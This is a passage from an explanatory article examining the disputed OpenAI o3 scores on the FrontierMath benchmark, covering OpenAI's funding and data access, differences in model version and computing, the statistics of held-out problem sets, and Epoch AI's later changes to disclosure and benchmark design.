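| Oostrom | Same pairs of drugs under different sponsors | Drug appears 49% more effective when its maker pays | Fairly strong for an effect of sponsorship, including which trials get published |
| Wolf and colleagues | Developer and independent studies of the same school programmes | Effects 1.7 times as large in developer studies | Moderate, but author and payer are mixed together |
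| Duflo and colleagues | Randomised experiment with 473 plants | False reports of compliance down by about 80%, pollution down by 0.21 standard deviations | Strong for the whole package in Gujarat, weak for any single part |

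## A worked check: OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Averages from medicine and education can't settle a dispute about one score, so a reader has to find out how each side produced its figure. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, is a good case to practise on. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. Both scores are out of date, since the best models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, but few such disputes are as well documented.

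### How the dispute arose

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 and kept its problems unpublished. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that earlier models from OpenAI and Google had solved less than 2% of the problems.

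When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November, it did not mention that OpenAI was paying for it. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the solutions. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming OpenAI publicly. Epoch asked before the launch but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement on 20 December. That day, a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to the solutions.

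Many of the mathematicians hadn't known either. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was involved, but not which one. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained about this in the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the secrecy had been a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful".

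At that point nobody outside OpenAI had checked the score. Epoch published its own result on 18 April, and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, pointed out that both the model and the set of problems might have changed since December.

### The two scores side by side

| Question | OpenAI's 25%, December 2024 | Epoch's 10%, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the problems come from? | Mathematicians wrote them for Epoch, unpublished | The same source, with more problems |
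| Could the system have met them? | OpenAI held problems and solutions, but denies using them in development | OpenAI had access to most of them |
| Who wrote the tasks? | Epoch's mathematicians | Epoch's mathematicians |
| Who owned them? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who ran the test? | OpenAI | Epoch |
| Which version? | A pre-release model | The released model |
| How much computing? | A large amount that OpenAI did not specify | Epoch's token limit, apparently 100,000 per problem |
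| Who decided what to publish? | OpenAI | Epoch |
| Who paid? | OpenAI, for the benchmark and the run | OpenAI, for the benchmark |

Epoch's test was independent of OpenAI in that Epoch ran it and was free to publish the results. Their agreement let Epoch evaluate any model on the problems, and Epoch reported its result even though it embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI had paid for the test and owned it, and Epoch could not show the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so a third team could not check either score independently.

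A third team couldn't check the answer key either. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Both o3 scores came from the older version. A faulty problem usually causes a right answer to be marked wrong, so both scores probably understated what o3 could do.

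### The promise not to train on the problems

Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to use the problems in training. Commenters on the post told Epoch to get the agreement in writing. One contributor to the benchmark replied that even a written promise would be hard to check, and that people often train on test data without noticing.

Others raised the better objection that OpenAI could tune its experimental models against the problems even without training on them. Rival developers couldn't do this, because only OpenAI had the problems.

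An OpenAI employee answered that point in a statement reproduced by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". According to the statement, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and looked at o3's results only after it chose the version to announce.

That account is specific and, if accurate, rules out both training and tuning for the December score, but it still rests on OpenAI's word. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed it but wrote in January that Epoch could not vouch for the 25% score until it had tested the model on a held-out set, which it was still developing. Besiroglu's first comment had given the impression that this set already existed.

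The scores make wholesale copying unlikely, because a model that had memorised the solutions to nearly every problem should have got far more than 25%. Quiet tuning could have added a few points and would be hard to detect. Epoch's lower figure is poor evidence of either copying or tuning, because OpenAI had access to most of the problems in that test too.

### Why the gap has no single cause

Chance can be ruled out first. FrontierMath had 180 problems in its November 2024 version, and Epoch's April test used 290. If OpenAI used the 180, the gap of 15 points has a standard error of

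√(0.25 × 0.75 / 180 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 290) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 points, which puts the 95% range at roughly 8 to 22 points.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible explanations. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing per problem, or the older set of problems. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs and couldn't tell which explanation was correct.

When OpenAI announced o3, Mark Chen, its head of research, attributed the 25% score to very heavy use of computing, Dataconomy (2025) reported. OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10%. Wenda Zhou, also of OpenAI, said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology. So OpenAI had not hidden the conditions, but the headline number was the best result from an unreleased system, and many readers took it as a forecast of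 how the product would perform.

There is good outside evidence that the model version and the amount of computing mattered. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested the December model and the released one on the same private tasks. In its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December model scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with the limits lifted. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, so ARC Prize left that run out of its ranking.

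The tester and the tasks stayed the same there, but the score still fell by at least 23 points. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model with less computing available. It also said that it had trained the December model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model directly on that benchmark. Even this cleaner comparison therefore can't show how much of the drop came from the model, its computing budget or its training data.

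The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. Suppose the 290 problems included all of the original 180 except, at most, the ten that Epoch had made public. A score of 25% on the 180 means o3 solved 45. Even if those 45 included all ten public problems, and o3 failed every problem Epoch had added, it would still have solved 35 of the 290, or 12%, which is more than the roughly 10% Epoch measured.

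Two other results suggest that who ran the test affected the score. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* listed the released o3 at 15.8% on FrontierMath, well below 25% and well above 10%, though its table doesn't give the computing budget or the set of problems. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI had reported 32% where Epoch got 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

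I think differences in model version and computing power explain most of the gap, but nobody can say how many points they account for.

### A design that could separate two causes

Nobody published the o3 runs needed to separate the causes. In this invented example, the developer and an outside evaluator each run the same version of a model, in their own set-ups, on problems the developer has seen (shared) and problems it hasn't (held-out).

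| | Shared problems | Held-out problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's run | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Outside run | 24% | 21% | 22.5% |
| Average | 27% | 23.5% | |

If the developer published only its score on the shared problems and the outsider only its score on the held-out ones, readers would see 30% against 21%, a gap of 9 points. With all four scores, they can work out how much of the gap comes from who ran the test and how much from which problems were used. Having the outsider run the test instead of the developer lowers the score by 6 points on the shared problems and 5 on the held-out ones, an average of 5.5. Switching from the shared problems to the held-out ones lowers it by 4 points in the developer's run and 3 in the outsider's, an average of 3.5. The two averages add up to the 9-point gap.

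Averaging evens out the effect of the order of the changes. Starting from 30%, changing the runner first gives 6 points to the runner and 3 to the problems, while changing the problems first gives 5 to the runner and 4 to the problems. The two orders differ by only one point here. If they differed by a lot, it would be more honest to report only the four scores, without dividing the gap between the runner and the problems.

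Each share could still have more than one cause. The runner's 5.5 points might come from the harness or the token budget. The 3.5 points might come from the developer's access or from the held-out problems being harder. A rival's model could serve as the control, because its developer has seen neither set. An older model plays the same role in a test with fresh questions.

The model version, computing budget and problem set all changed between the December o3 result and the result for the released model. With two options for each, there are 8 possible runs, or 16 if the harness is counted separately. OpenAI and Epoch had published two of them. Epoch couldn't have done the rest alone, because OpenAI never released the December model. OpenAI could have done a useful part of that work by running the released o3 on December's problems in December's set-up.

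### What 50 held-out problems can detect

Epoch's main remedy was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. At a score of 25%, the standard error on 50 problems is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.061,

so the 95% range is about 12 points either way, from 13% to 37%. Getting it down to 5 points either way would take about 300 held-out problems, as many as OpenAI had commissioned in total.

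Comparing the held-out score with the score on the shared problems is no more precise. Suppose that a model's real ability is 15% but access has raised its score on 250 shared problems to 25%. A comparison using 50 held-out problems would detect this serious distortion, at the usual 95% standard, only about 40% of the time. The hypothetical 3.5-point effect would be too small to distinguish from chance. A small held-out set is useful mainly for catching a model that has memorised most of the answers.

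Epoch AI's 2026 test of GPT-5.4 illustrates the problem. Epoch disclosed in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that OpenAI by then had access to all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and to the solutions of 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. The 95% range for this 10-point gap runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the result is compatible with no advantage from access and with a very large one.

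In Tier 4, the hardest part, the gap was reversed, and OpenAI's models did better on the problems OpenAI did not have. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withheld both for the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%), and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence of over-fitting in this result. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones.

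Epoch's reading is fair, but these results don't rule out over-fitting. The withheld problems may just be easier. If a rival's models scored 45 points higher on them than on the shared problems, and OpenAI's scored only 30 points higher, that would suggest access had helped OpenAI. Epoch could easily add rivals' scores on both groups to its reports.

Published mathematics may also make a withheld problem easier to solve. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

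### What Epoch changed

Disclosure improved most. Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such arrangements from the start. Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's front page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that OpenAI supports the project, and on the results pages that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

Epoch has also disclosed a payment from another developer. In July 2025 xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement, kept editorial control and published a score of 2% on Tier 4. (Technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted those as wrong.)

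The held-out problems became more numerous and more secret. Under the January 2025 plan, OpenAI would still see the questions but not the solutions, so its staff could in principle have worked out the answers. For the 20 withheld problems in Tier 4, OpenAI could not see the questions either.

Epoch took similar care when it tested Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of agents for research mathematics. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work during the test, so the problems were well protected against exposure. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. But that score is hard to compare with others on the leaderboard because the system had no limit on tokens or model calls, and Epoch normally sets one.

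Ownership of the original problems did not change, but in July 2026 Epoch launched a new benchmark that it owns alone, FrontierMath: Open Problems. It consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there is no answer key for a developer to obtain. A program checks each proposed solution. Epoch sells access to these programs to anyone, and OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

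### FrontierMath in late 2026

The corrected version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. Epoch allows a million tokens per problem. It raised this limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching the old one. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

That access matters less than it did, because models can now solve nearly all of the problems. OpenAI reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page that compares models, lists the best score so far as 100%, which means the model with that score also solved any problems Epoch withheld.

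Scores on small problem sets are still hard to compare. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's announcement first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a Tier 4 score of 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes, and said most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version, harness and run. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points, and the drop from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four problems.

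Epoch has since added a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Under the rules described in Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, an AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in the proof-checking language Lean, within a fixed budget. Fixing the budget in advance removes one of the differences that made o3's two scores hard to compare.
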